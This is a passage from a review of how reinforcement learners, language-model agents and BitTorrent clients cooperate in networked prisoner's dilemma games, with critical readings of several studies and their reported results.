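| Last action | New w if s is positive | New w if s is negative |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | w + (1 − w)s | w + ws |
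| Defected | w − ws | w − (1 − w)s |

Suppose an agent with four neighbours starts at w = 0.5, with A = 0.5 and β = 0.4. The payoffs are those of Ezaki and colleagues, T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Four rounds might go as follows.

| Round | Action | Cooperating neighbours | Average payoff | s | New w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | 2 | 1.5 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| 2 | Cooperates | 0 | 0 | −0.20 | 0.55 |
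| 3 | Defects | 1 | 2 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| 4 | Defects | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

The agent does not observe its neighbours' actions, but its payoff depends on them. If it has just cooperated at w = 0.5, its new w is 0.40 when no neighbour cooperated and 0.88 when all four did. If it has just defected, the values are 0.40 and 0.03. A defector always earns at least 1, which is above the aspiration level. It earns most when its neighbours cooperate, so defection is reinforced most strongly in cooperative neighbourhoods.

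This resembles the moody pattern that Grujić and colleagues found in Madrid, including the slight fall in cooperation among people who had just defected. When Ezaki and colleagues simulated 100 such agents on a wrapped grid for 25 rounds, this fall was mild or absent. Agents who have just defected usually have a low w already, so it can't drop much further.

The pattern appeared when A was between S and P and β wasn't too small. At A = 2, mutual defection was disappointing, so agents often switched back to cooperation after defecting, unlike people in the lattice experiments. At A = −1, every outcome was satisfactory and the pattern mostly disappeared. Agents behaved similarly whether they had four neighbours each on a random network or played everyone else in a group of five. The learners still showed the pattern when unconditional defectors made up half the population.

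### Learning how to be moody

Cimini and Sánchez (2014) had already applied the Bush-Mosteller model differently in *Learning dynamics explains human behaviour in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*. Their agents followed the moody rule from the start. They cooperated with probability px + r after cooperating, where x is the share of neighbours who cooperated, and with probability q after defecting. Agents learned by using each payoff to adjust the parameters that had determined their latest choice, either q alone or both p and r.

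Cimini and Sánchez used networks and payoffs similar to those in their comparison of seven update rules. When the aspiration level was between P and R, reward learning again produced much the same level of cooperation on every network, this time about 30%. The values of p, q and r also settled in the same ranges on every network, whatever their starting distribution. Cimini and Sánchez judged these values compatible with the experiments.

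The other six rules failed this test. Under the four rules that copied successful neighbours, usually only one combination of p, q and r survived in each simulation, and it differed from one simulation to the next. The same happened when agents copied a random neighbour. Best response drove q and r to zero, so everyone defected. A mixture of best response and reward learning gave realistic results only when reward learning had the greater weight.

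Ezaki and colleagues object that this model assumes much of what it is meant to explain. An agent always adjusts p and r together, and each adjustment shrinks the difference between them. Once p and r are equal, an agent that has just cooperated cooperates again with probability p(1 + x), so agents must respond to their neighbours after cooperating unless they stop cooperating altogether.

The formula also implies that an agent who has cooperated is twice as likely to do so again when all its neighbours cooperated as when none did. On the grid in Aragón, people who had cooperated did so again 58% of the time when all their neighbours had cooperated and 46% of the time when none had, so the model's agents respond to their neighbours far more than people did.

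The two models also differ in how people judge mutual defection, which has to be disappointing in Cimini and Sánchez's model but satisfactory in the model of Ezaki and colleagues.

### Can data reveal which rule people use?

The simulations by Ezaki and colleagues show that conditional cooperation in data doesn't prove that people watched their neighbours. Under single-action play with a fixed number of neighbours, an agent's action and payoff together usually reveal how many neighbours cooperated. In the example above, a cooperator who averages 1.5 must have had two cooperating neighbours. A regression that predicts people's next action from their own last action and their neighbours' cooperation can't show whether they responded to those neighbours or to their own earnings.

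The pooled analysis of the lattice experiments doesn't settle whether people learn from their own payoffs either, although it is evidence against copying successful neighbours. People who had taken the same action and had the same number of cooperating neighbours had also earned the same amount, so comparing them can't rule out learning from one's own payoff.

The two explanations differ in that the moody rule depends only on the last round, while w depends on all previous rounds. Horita, Takezawa and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior*, fitted both kinds of model to the choices of people who played 20 rounds in groups of four. A cooperator gave up 3c so that each of the three others received 2c. Some participants kept the same partners, while others got new ones every round.

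With fixed partners, people cooperated more when more of their partners had, even after defecting themselves. Their own last action affected how much they cooperated overall but did not significantly change how strongly they responded to others, so they were conditional cooperators but not strictly moody ones. The Bush-Mosteller model fitted their choices about as well as a moody rule did. So did the Roth-Erev model, in which an agent keeps a running score for each action. With changing partners, both learning models fitted better than the moody rule.

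This is weaker support for reward learning than it seems. Participants saw everyone's decisions and payoffs after each round, so they could have responded to those directly. The fitted aspiration level was also below the lowest possible payoff, and in the earlier simulations the pattern had mostly disappeared at such levels. With an aspiration level that low, the standard formula lowers w after every defection, and lowers it most in a cooperative group, so it can't directly produce the rise in cooperation that Horita and colleagues observed among people who had just defected. Their simulations of the fitted models did reproduce the observed pattern, presumably because groups came to differ in how cooperative they were, so that agents with cooperative partners tended to be more cooperative themselves.

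Experimenters could distinguish conditional cooperators from reward learners by adding a random bonus or penalty to each participant's payoff. Conditional cooperators would ignore it, but reward learners would become more likely to repeat whatever they had done before a bonus.

Reward learning may also explain why fixed networks helped cooperation in some experiments and not in others. In *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, Ezaki and Masuda (2017) report that the Bush-Mosteller model approximately reproduces both outcomes as b/c and the number of neighbours, k, vary. One reason may be that, in a donation game, a learner with an aspiration level of zero is satisfied with cooperating whenever its payoff is positive, and one cooperating neighbour is enough for that if b/c > k.

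### Agents with feelings about their neighbours

Jung and Hoey based the agents in *Socio-Affective Agents as Models of Human Behaviour in the Networked Prisoner's Dilemma* on affect control theory, a sociological theory that people try to act in ways that fit their shared feelings about who they and others are. The theory describes every person and action by how good, powerful and active they seem. In the default version, each agent saw itself and its opponent as some mixture of "friend" and "scrooge". It searched for actions that would earn a high reward, giving priority to those that fitted these identities. Since the model allowed for only one opponent, each agent treated its neighbours as a single player whose action was the average of theirs.

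The simulations had 169 agents, 60 rounds, three networks and three sets of payoffs. As in the experiments with people, the network made little difference to cooperation, and defectors earned more than cooperators. But cooperation typically fell by less than five percentage points, while cooperation among people usually starts at 55–70% and drops to 20–40%.

The abstract reports moody conditional cooperation in over two-thirds of cases, which is hard to reconcile with the detailed results. With the default feelings, agents were always more likely to cooperate after cooperating, but they responded significantly to their neighbours in only 22% of combinations. With feelings measured in a survey of human players, they responded to their neighbours in 44% of combinations, but their own last action had the expected effect in only 4%. So both parts of the pattern can have occurred together in at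 most 22% of combinations with the default feelings and 4% with the surveyed ones.

Jung and Hoey also simulated agents who copied either a random neighbour or the best earner. These imitators passed both tests in every combination. Unlike groups of people, however, most of their populations moved towards full defection or high cooperation. Imitators and reward learners can both look like moody conditional cooperators in aggregate data, so researchers also need to check how cooperation changes over time and what information people use.

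### Q-learning and what the state records

A Bush-Mosteller learner has one chance of cooperating for all circumstances and considers only its latest payoff. Q-learning, a standard method in artificial intelligence, lets an agent learn a different action for each circumstance and take later rounds into account. The agent keeps a table with a value, Q, for each action in each state, where the state is whatever the agent records about its situation. It usually picks the action with the higher value, but with probability ε it explores by choosing at random. After each round, it updates the value of the action it took:

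new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (payoff + δ × highest Q in the next state).

The learning rate, α, sets how quickly new experience replaces old. The discount factor, δ, is the weight on the next round, as in equilibrium theory.

Many of these studies use T = 1.1, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.1, which is a donation game with b/c = 11. Suppose an agent's neighbours cooperate until it defects, and then defect forever. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, continued cooperation is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, while defecting is worth only 1.1. If the neighbours didn't react, defecting once and then cooperating again would be worth 1.1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.1, slightly more than continued cooperation. The agent can learn to cooperate for the sake of later rounds only if its neighbours react and its state lets it detect the consequences.

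Some agents record nothing, so they have only one value for each action. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that mutual defection is the only true equilibrium for two such learners in a donation game. Learners that start with a high enough value for cooperation can still keep cooperating if their exploration rate ε is below 1 − √(c/b), or 0.42 when b = 3 and c = 1. When both favour defection, the value of defection soon falls, while cooperation keeps its high value because they rarely try it. More exploration corrects this overestimate and ends the cooperation.

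Other agents record only their own last action. On a full grid they mostly defect, because they can't tell cooperative surroundings from uncooperative ones. In *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning*, Mangold, Fernandes and Vainstein (2025) found more cooperation when they left some of the grid empty. But this was largely because isolated agents earned nothing from either action, so they chose at random.

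Agents that also record their neighbours' actions can learn to respond to them. In *Evolution of cooperation in a bimodal mixture of conditional cooperators*, Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2025) let each agent on a grid count the cooperators among itself and its four neighbours, which gives six states. Agents cooperated about 47% of the time. In *Catalytic evolution of cooperation in a population with behavioural bimodality*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recorded the agent's own action and the number of cooperating neighbours separately, which gives ten states. Agents cooperated about 29% of the time. The payoffs and learning parameters were the same in both studies, so a more detailed state doesn't necessarily increase cooperation.

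These learners often become conditional cooperators. When Zhao and colleagues mixed them with agents who followed a fixed threshold rule, the learners came to favour cooperation if at least four of the five agents in their neighbourhood had cooperated, and defection if two or fewer had. Unlike threshold agents, they could change these preferences when their surroundings changed.

### How many neighbours a learner can handle

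Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, varied the number of neighbours from 1 to 12 on a grid. Each agent's state was the number of its neighbours that cooperated. Cooperation peaked at three neighbours. On a scale-free network, agents with four neighbours cooperated most and hubs hardly ever did. In models where agents instead copy those with high total earnings, cooperating hubs often support cooperation.

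Ku and colleagues attribute the peak to a balance between too little information and too much. An agent with 12 neighbours has 13 states to learn about and rarely encounters the most cooperative ones. In their simulations, such agents never formed a stable policy. They typically cooperated for one round before defecting again, while agents with three neighbours cooperated for about six.

The low cooperation with very few neighbours may instead be due to one-way links. Each agent on the grid seems to have drawn its own neighbours at random from the four nearest, so it could respond to an agent that wasn't responding to it. An agent with one neighbour would have only a 25% chance that the link ran both ways. Two Q-learners who play each other can cooperate at a high rate, so a single partner isn't necessarily too few. But one-way links can't explain the scale-free results, where agents with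 two neighbours also cooperated less than those with four.

### Patience, learning rate and exploration

Learners need a far higher discount factor δ to cooperate than equilibrium theory suggests. With b/c = 11, grim trigger can deter a first defection whenever δ is at least 0.09. But when Ku and colleagues lowered δ from 0.9 to 0.7, cooperation became negligible for every number of neighbours. One likely reason is that a single agent's defection changes each neighbour's count by only one, which may not change what that neighbour does.

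A low learning rate (α) usually helps as well. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations of two learners with b/c = 6. Cooperation was high when α was low and δ was high, moderate when both were low, and absent in much of the remaining range. *Emergence of cooperation* (2026) and *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (2026) also report that a low α and a high δ help cooperation, though their agents have reputations. According to the second of these, slow learning stops agents from settling on defection too early.

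The effect of the learning rate α on cooperation can reverse when agents have many neighbours. Ku and colleagues found that faster learning reduced cooperation in small neighbourhoods but increased it in large ones, where agents visit many states too rarely for slow learning to work.

Exploration affects which cooperative rules can last. Geng and colleagues studied two learners that remember both players' last actions. Win-stay, lose-shift can be stable if δ > c/(b − c), which is 1/2 when b = 3 and c = 1. Grim trigger requires only δ > c/b, but it becomes unstable when exploration is rare and δ is high. Tit-for-tat is never stable, because a learner facing it does better by always cooperating if δ > c/b and always defecting if δ is lower. *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* adds that win-stay, lose-shift is stable only if exploration is rare.

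Some randomness is useful, though, because it can move agents out of mutual defection. An agent that updates its values after a small batch of games has noisier estimates of how much reward each action brings. Geng and colleagues found that this noise is proportional to 1/√B, where B is the number of games in the batch. In their simulations of a public goods game whose returns fell after defection, agents on sparser networks learned to cooperate sooner, probably because they had fewer games to learn from between updates.

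These agents learn very slowly. Ku and colleagues ran their simulations for two million rounds, whereas people in the lattice experiments played about 25 to 160. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025), a study of two Q-learners, finds that much depends on the exploration rate and notes that an agent might need many lifetimes to learn to cooperate. If people respond to neighbours as Q-learners would, they must have learned most of that behaviour before the experiment.

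### When the neighbours are learning too

Q-learning can find the best policy for a single agent in an environment with fixed rules, if the agent explores enough. On a network, an agent's neighbours are part of its environment, and they are also learning. An action that earned a high reward in a given state may earn a low one when the agent next reaches that state, because its neighbours have changed their responses.

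The earlier example shows how easily a change in neighbours' behaviour can upset a policy. Suppose an agent's neighbours have ignored its occasional defections, so it values defection at 10.1 and cooperation at 10. The neighbours then learn to retaliate, and its next defection is worth only 1.1. With a learning rate of α = 0.1, the agent's value for defection drops to 0.9 × 10.1 + 0.1 × 1.1 = 9.2. The agent now prefers to cooperate, which changes its neighbours' rewards and leads them to revise their own values.

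Sheng et al. and Zhao et al. both observed such swings in mixed populations. Learners in a cooperative neighbourhood found that defection earned higher rewards. Their defections reduced cooperation around them, and they then returned to cooperating.

In theory, agents can avoid the problem by taking turns, so that each learns while the other's strategy stays fixed. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) contrasts this with learning in which both strategies change at once. When all the agents learn at the same time, the population behaves as a dynamical system, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that such systems may settle down, cycle or become chaotic.

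Cooperation can last even when agents keep changing strategies. In another simulation, Geng and colleagues let agents learn which reciprocal strategy to use, instead of which action to take. The population moved from unconditional defection through tit-for-tat to generous tit-for-tat. It then kept cycling between generous tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperation and a rule that does the opposite of tit-for-tat, while cooperation stayed close to 100%.

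Neighbours with fixed rules make an agent's environment more predictable. Sheng and colleagues mixed Q-learners with agents who repeated the last action of one randomly chosen neighbour, a version of tit-for-tat for single-action play. With only learners, the cooperation rate was 29%, and with only tit-for-tat agents, it stayed near its starting level of 50%. Almost everyone cooperated when tit-for-tat agents made up more than 80% but less than 100% of the population.

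A short calculation suggests why cooperation was worth learning. If all k of a learner's neighbours play this version of tit-for-tat, each has a 1/k chance of copying the learner, so cooperating gains the learner one extra cooperating neighbour in the next round, on average. The learner gives up kc now for a later benefit worth δb, so the benefit from the next round alone justifies cooperating if b/c > k/δ. With four neighbours and δ = 0.9, the required ratio is 4.4, well below the 11 in the simulations. This condition is close to b/c > k, but it comes from reciprocity rather than from agents copying neighbours who earn more.

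More demanding neighbours can have the opposite effect. Zhao and colleagues mixed learners with agents who cooperated only if at least three agents in their neighbourhood had done so. Cooperation was highest when these threshold agents made up about 30% of the population, because learners cooperated often enough to meet their condition. When there were many more threshold agents, they were mostly neighbours of one another and kept defecting. Learners could no longer earn anything by trying to get them to cooperate, so they began to defect too.

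## Language-model agents on networks

A large language model generates text in response to a prompt. To turn one into a player, researchers describe the game in words, add what happened in earlier rounds, and treat the model's reply as its move. Unlike a Q-learner, such an agent doesn't update stored values as it plays. It can respond to its neighbours' actions or its own past earnings only if they appear in the prompt. Researchers can therefore test how an agent's memory or its view of its neighbours affects cooperation by leaving that information out of the prompt.

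### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a ring

Han, Battu and colleagues (2025), in *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents*, reran Rand and colleagues' ring experiment with two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They asked the model to pretend to be a human playing a prisoner's dilemma in a laboratory and to aim for as many points as possible (the prompts appear in an earlier preprint, Han, Battu and colleagues 2024). After each round, they told it what its neighbours had chosen and earned. All the rounds took place in one conversation, so the model could also refer back to earlier rounds.

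In groups of eight where each player had two neighbours and b/c = 6, people had cooperated more when their neighbours stayed the same than when they were shuffled. GPT-4 did the opposite. GPT-3.5 failed to sustain cooperation on the fixed ring and tended to fall into a two-round cycle, which people don't do. Han and colleagues ran each condition only five times.

They then put 25 agents on rings with two, four or six neighbours (k) and a b/c of 2, 4 or 6. GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time in every combination. The paper's discussion gives conflicting accounts of GPT-4. One paragraph reports that it tends to establish cooperation whenever b/c is at least k, but the next reports "minimal sensitivity" to both b/c and k in both models. The detailed results fit the first account better, since GPT-4 cooperated at high rates with two neighbours and much less on denser rings where b/c was no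 higher than k.

An agent following the break-even rule would behave similarly, because the benefit from one cooperating neighbour equals its total cost of cooperating when b/c equals k. GPT-4 could therefore have produced its results without recognising the network or copying successful neighbours.

Defectors earned more than cooperators in every condition, with both models. In Rand and colleagues' data on people, defectors also earned slightly more when b/c exceeded k. Han and colleagues believe cooperators did better in those conditions, so the contrast between the models and people is weaker than they suggest.

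Han and colleagues also gave a single agent four programmed neighbours. All four cooperated for five rounds, and then one, two or three of them began to defect. Anthropic's Claude and GPT-4 cooperated at high rates at first but almost stopped when three neighbours defected. GPT-3.5 and Mistral's Mixtral started with cooperation rates closer to 50%. At least two of the four models responded strongly to their neighbours, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that language models don't adapt to changing social conditions.

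Small open models also cooperate readily with changing partners. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, tested five of them in two-player games. The researchers told the models that their partners would change. With a new partner every round, people had cooperated 28.5% of the time, while several of the models cooperated more than 80% of the time. This cooperation can't depend on clusters or lasting relationships, so it probably reflects a general tendency to cooperate.

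### Llama 4 in place of the students

Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, repeated the Aragón experiment with language models in place of the 1,229 students. They used the same two networks, the same payoffs and, in the shuffled control, the same sequence of changing links.

Each agent saw only its own and each neighbour's choice and earnings from the previous round. The prompts labelled the two actions GREEN and BROWN to make the model less likely to recognise the prisoner's dilemma. They also instructed each agent to maximise its own earnings and described its neighbours as humans. According to Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues, describing the neighbours as humans substantially affected behaviour, so the results may not apply to agents that expect to play other agents.

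The prompt template for later rounds doesn't repeat the payoff table, which could also matter. Unless the software kept the opening instructions in the agents' context, they had to work out from a single round's earnings which colour paid better.

The researchers first tried nine open-weight models on the 625-agent grid. Average cooperation varied widely and was highest for Qwen3 32B. Versions of Llama with altered alignment training behaved differently from the originals. Llama 4's average was closest to the students', so the researchers used it for most of the remaining analysis. Because they chose it for this similarity, the similarity is only weak evidence that it behaves like people. The other network and the shuffled controls provide better tests.

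In the table, "spread" is the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates, in percentage points.

| Condition | Students' average | Llama 4's average | Students' spread | Llama 4's spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed neighbours | 36.8% | 29.1% | 17.0 | 6.9 |
| Varied network, fixed neighbours | 40.5% | 31.4% | 15.8 | 14.8 |
| Grid, shuffled neighbours | 29.2% | 23.8% | 20.9 | 4.7 |
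| Varied network, shuffled neighbours | 32.2% | 36.1% | 20.9 | 8.9 |

As with the students, the agents' cooperation fell early, then levelled off, and was similar on the two fixed networks. Shuffling reduced cooperation on the grid but increased it on the varied network, so lasting links had no consistent benefit.

On the fixed grid, the agents' cooperation rates varied little more than they would by chance. If every agent cooperated with a probability of 29.1% in each of 51 rounds, chance would produce a spread of 6.4 percentage points, close to the observed 6.9. For the students, chance would produce a spread of 6.8 points, far below the observed 17.0. The agents varied much more on the network where they had different numbers of neighbours. Giving them different personas, or varying how randomly the model chose its words, made little difference.

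Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also compared the students with coin-flippers, but concluded that chance could largely explain the variety among students on the grid, because the coin-flippers matched the students' distribution about as well as the best simulation did. Neither matched it closely, so the comparison doesn't show that the students differed only by chance.

The agents also responded differently to their neighbours. On the fixed grid, their chance of cooperating again after cooperating differed from the students' by an average of 39 percentage points. After a defection, the average difference was 22 points, and the agents were more likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours had cooperated, whereas the students were slightly less likely to. The agents' responses were similar across 20 repeated simulations.

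Similar average cooperation rates are weak evidence of similar behaviour, because agents that ignored their neighbours and cooperated at random 36.8% of the time would match the students' average on the grid.

Because some students may have played at random, the researchers also replaced 20% of the agents with ones that chose each action with equal probability. On the fixed networks, the rise and fall of cooperation then resembled the students' more closely. On the varied network, the correlation between the two series rose from 0.62 to 0.74. On the grid, the average error in the response after cooperating fell from 39 points to 25.

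Part of that improvement is automatic, because random agents pull the average response towards 50% and make it less dependent on neighbours. A large mismatch still remained. The researchers chose 20% after trying a range of values, so it isn't an estimate of how many students played at random.

### Separate actions for each neighbour

In *NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025), agents chose a separate action for each neighbour. Fifty agents, all running on a small version of Llama, played 20 rounds with payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Each had a personality based on one of the 16 Myers-Briggs types. Before each move, the agent saw its history with that neighbour, the neighbour's personality type, and the share of its whole neighbourhood that had cooperated in the last round.

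The average cooperation rate, meaning the share of links on which both agents cooperated, was 47.8% on a regular network, where everyone had four neighbours, and 36.7% on a small-world network with half its links moved at random. From the payoffs, we can calculate that individual agents cooperated in about 67% of their moves on the regular network and 58% on the small-world network.

Qiu repeated the comparison with two other random seeds, two other models, and networks of 100 and 300 agents. Cooperation was always highest on the regular network, lower on the lightly rewired one, and lowest on the heavily rewired one. But the differences were often small, and the choice of seed affected cooperation more than the choice of network did. On the regular network alone, the cooperation rate ranged from 47.8% to 64.6% across the three seeds.

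Qiu attributes the pattern to clustering, arguing that tightly knit neighbourhoods protect cooperators on the regular network, while shortcuts let defection reach distant clusters. Qiu's own measurements of the networks don't support this explanation.

| Network | Clustering coefficient | Average distance | Links with mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 0.090 | 3.04 | 47.8% |
| Small-world, 10% of links moved | 0.343 | 3.64 | 45.6% |
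| Small-world, 50% of links moved | 0.138 | 2.97 | 36.7% |
| Scale-free | 0.261 | 2.50 | 42.0% |

The regular network had the most cooperation but the least clustering, and its average distance between agents was shorter than the lightly rewired network's. Neither clustering nor a lack of shortcuts can therefore explain its advantage. Qiu calls it a lattice, but a ring of 50 agents linked to their two nearest neighbours on each side would have a clustering coefficient of 0.5 and an average distance of 6.6. The reported values look more like those of a random network in which everyone has exactly four links.

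Unequal numbers of neighbours may be a better explanation. Everyone has the same number on the regular network, while the numbers vary on the rewired network and vary much more on scale-free networks. With both of the other seeds and on both larger networks, cooperation was highest on the regular network and lowest on the scale-free one. This order didn't appear in the original simulations or with the other two models, so this explanation also needs a direct test. Researchers could compare networks that have the same clustering but differ in how unequal the numbers of neighbours are, and then networks that differ only in clustering.

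### Removing neighbourhood information or memory

When Qiu removed the information about the whole neighbourhood, mutual cooperation fell from 37–48% to 23–25%. On the regular network, individual cooperation fell from about 67% to 43%. The differences between networks also nearly disappeared. This makes sense under link-by-link play, because an agent that sees only its history with one neighbour cannot respond to what happens on its other links.

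Qiu suggests that the neighbourhood information makes agents conform or cooperate conditionally. But removing that information also removed the statement that the agent was in a network, which might itself have encouraged cooperation. Showing agents a randomly chosen percentage would separate the two effects. If agents were responding only to the statement, cooperation would stay high whatever the percentage.

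Removing the history of past moves barely changed average cooperation, which was 49.0% with the history and 49.3% without it. Qiu concludes that personality matters more than reciprocity. However, this test used only two-player games, so it doesn't show how agents on a network would behave without memory. An unchanged average also doesn't rule out reciprocity, which could increase cooperation in some pairs and reduce it in others. A more direct test would compare an agent's next move after its partner cooperated with its next move after its partner defected.

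In two-player games, agents described as having "feeling" personalities cooperated 76% of the time, and those with "thinking" personalities 22%. When Qiu removed all personality information, cooperation fell to 7%. Cooperation in the network experiments therefore depends heavily on the personality descriptions that the researcher wrote.

Qiu also changed the personalities of the best-connected 10% of agents on scale-free networks. Mutual cooperation was 43.8% when personalities were random, 67.5% when these five hubs had a warm, cooperative personality, and 28.0% when they had a commanding, goal-oriented one. The effect had the same direction with other seeds and on larger networks.

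Hubs support cooperation in some evolutionary models because their neighbours copy them, but these results can be explained without copying. By a rough calculation, 40% to 50% of all links on such a network involve at least one of the five hubs, so much of the difference could come from the hubs' own moves. Counting mutual cooperation only on links that don't involve a hub would show how far the hubs' influence spread.

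### Evolving prompts and strategies

*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* studies agents whose instructions evolve, whereas in the experiments so far each agent keeps the same instructions throughout. Its 50 agents all run on OpenAI's GPT-4o and follow strategies written as prompts in English, French or Hindi. The prompts reproduce and mutate for 100 generations while the agents play on several kinds of network.

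Cooperation persisted in all three languages and on every network. It was highest on scale-free networks, while stars and complete networks produced extreme swings. More cooperative agents also had higher fitness on most networks, but not on stars or complete networks. This broadly agrees with the theory for memoryless agents under death-birth updating, in which selection never favours cooperation on either structure. Strategies in Hindi drifted towards defection, and those in French were the most volatile.

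Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, applied an evolutionary rule to strategies written by newer models, but without a network. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies and then turned them into computer programs. Twelve agents started with these attitudes, and agents with higher payoffs were more likely to have their attitude copied. Zúñiga Bolívar ran this process 500 times for each combination of model, prompt style and starting conditions.

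When the three attitudes started out equally common and agents made no mistakes, aggression took over in 2% to 27% of runs, depending on the model and prompt, compared with 33% expected by chance. When each action had a 10% chance of being reversed, the range rose to 14% to 40%, so mistakes removed much of the disadvantage of aggressive strategies. With the same rate of mistakes and eight aggressive agents out of 12 at the start, aggression took over in 52% to 77% of runs, close to its starting share of 67%.

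Any agent in this population could replace any other, so cooperators couldn't cluster. The results therefore concern reciprocity between pairs and don't show whether a network would protect these strategies from the effects of mistakes.

### What newer models do in pairs

A limited search of preprints up to December 2026 found no network experiments in which current frontier models choose their own moves. Studies of pairs offer some clues about how newer models might behave on a network.

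In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) asked each model what it would do in the first round and after every possible outcome of the last round. They repeated each question 50 times, using payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and neutral labels for the two actions. Every model always cooperated after mutual cooperation, and only Gemini sometimes defected in the first round.

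The other responses varied widely. We can use them to calculate how long two copies of the same model would take to return to mutual cooperation after one defected by mistake.

| Model | Cooperates after its partner alone defected | Cooperates after it alone defected | Cooperates after both defected | Average recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% | 100% | They take turns defecting until another mistake |
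| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 2% | 42% | About 10 rounds |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% | They never recover |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 54% | Almost always | About 3 rounds |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26% | 98% | 56% | About 4 rounds |

Under link-by-link play, a model that treated each neighbour separately would confine any of these problems to the link where the mistake happened. Claude's strategy would recover from its alternating pattern after one more mistake by either player. It did best in tournaments among the five models' strategies, winning 12 of the 15 that included games against copies of itself.

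Some strategies changed when models were asked to respond to the last two rounds. Claude, for example, sometimes defected after a round of mutual cooperation if its partner had exploited it in the round before that, so more memory can make a model less forgiving.

Only some of the models adjusted to the chance of another round. Gemini and GPT-5 cooperated less when the game was more likely to end, but Claude and Llama kept the same strategies even when each round had a 50% chance of being the last. In a ten-round game whose length the players knew, only GPT-5 defected in the final round.

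Instructions had a stronger effect. When the prompt included a sentence telling models to maximise their own points, Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o defected almost constantly, while GPT-5 and Llama remained conditional cooperators. Han and colleagues, like Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues, gave their agents similar goals, so Pal and colleagues' results suggest that the level of cooperation in those network experiments may depend partly on the sentence stating the goal.

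Models can still cooperate when pursuing their own points. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave that goal to six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, in four games that included the prisoner's dilemma. It scaled payoffs so that 0 meant universal defection and 1 meant full cooperation. The average payoff was 0.59 when partners stayed the same, and 0.32 when partners changed every round and agents could see their new partner's recent actions. It fell to 0.23 when agents also had information about that partner's earlier partners.

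These models, unlike GPT-4 on the ring, did better with lasting partners. Agents with changing partners could still judge one another by reputation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the same partners. But they used that information poorly, cooperating less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no history. With fixed partners in the prisoner's dilemma, seeing two, three or four past rounds made little difference.

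Results for one model may not hold for another. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that cooperation differs between providers and between generations of models. A network experiment that uses copies of one model in every position therefore can't show how a mixed population would behave.

A model's strategy for playing one partner also doesn't determine what it would do under single-action play when three neighbours have cooperated and one has defected. The closest case in Tewolde and colleagues' experiments is a three-player public goods game, in which each choice affects both of the other players. Even with fixed partners, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3 often defected in the first round of that game, when there was no earlier defection to retaliate against.

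## A deployed case: tit-for-tat in file sharing

BitTorrent is a protocol for distributing large files, first released in 2001. The programs that run it, called clients, follow a version of tit-for-tat on networks of strangers' computers. In *Do incentives build robustness in BitTorrent?*, Piatek, Isdal and colleagues (2007) observed 301,595 internet addresses in 160 countries using it over 48 hours in April 2006.

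People who want the same file form a swarm. BitTorrent cuts the file into pieces, typically a quarter of a megabyte each, and downloaders send one another the pieces they already have. A peer that has the complete file is a seed. A server called the tracker sends each newcomer a random list of peers, and the newcomer's neighbours are the ones it connects to. Most clients have 50 to 100 neighbours.

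### How a client chooses whom to help

BitTorrent's creator, Bram Cohen, described the rule in *Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent* (Cohen, 2003). A client uploads to only a few neighbours at a time, four by default, and "chokes" the others, meaning it temporarily refuses to upload to them.

1. The client measures how fast each neighbour has been uploading to it, averaged over about 20 seconds.
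2. Every ten seconds, it gives three of its slots to the neighbours that uploaded fastest.
3. It gives the fourth slot to another neighbour, whatever that neighbour has uploaded. Every 30 seconds it moves this trial slot to someone else. That is long enough for the neighbour to respond and for both transfers to reach full speed.
4. If more than a minute passes without a piece from a particular neighbour, the client stops uploading to it except through a trial. This often leaves room for more trials.

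Earlier versions of BitTorrent compared how much peers had exchanged over the long term. Cohen reports that this worked badly because the value of bandwidth changes quickly as peers come and go, so BitTorrent's short memory was a deliberate choice.

### The protocol as a repeated game

| Part of the game | In BitTorrent |
|---|---|
| Action | Upload to a neighbour or choke it, separately on each link |
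| Memory | The neighbour's upload speed over the last 20 seconds |
| Cooperating first, and forgiveness | The trial slot, open to newcomers and to neighbours that have given nothing |
| Change of partner | A faster neighbour can take a slower one's slot every ten seconds |

A client responds to each neighbour separately, so it can punish free riders without punishing others, much as people did in experiments by cutting ties. It also trades with only a few neighbours at once, and evolutionary models suggest tit-for-tat does best when agents have few partners.

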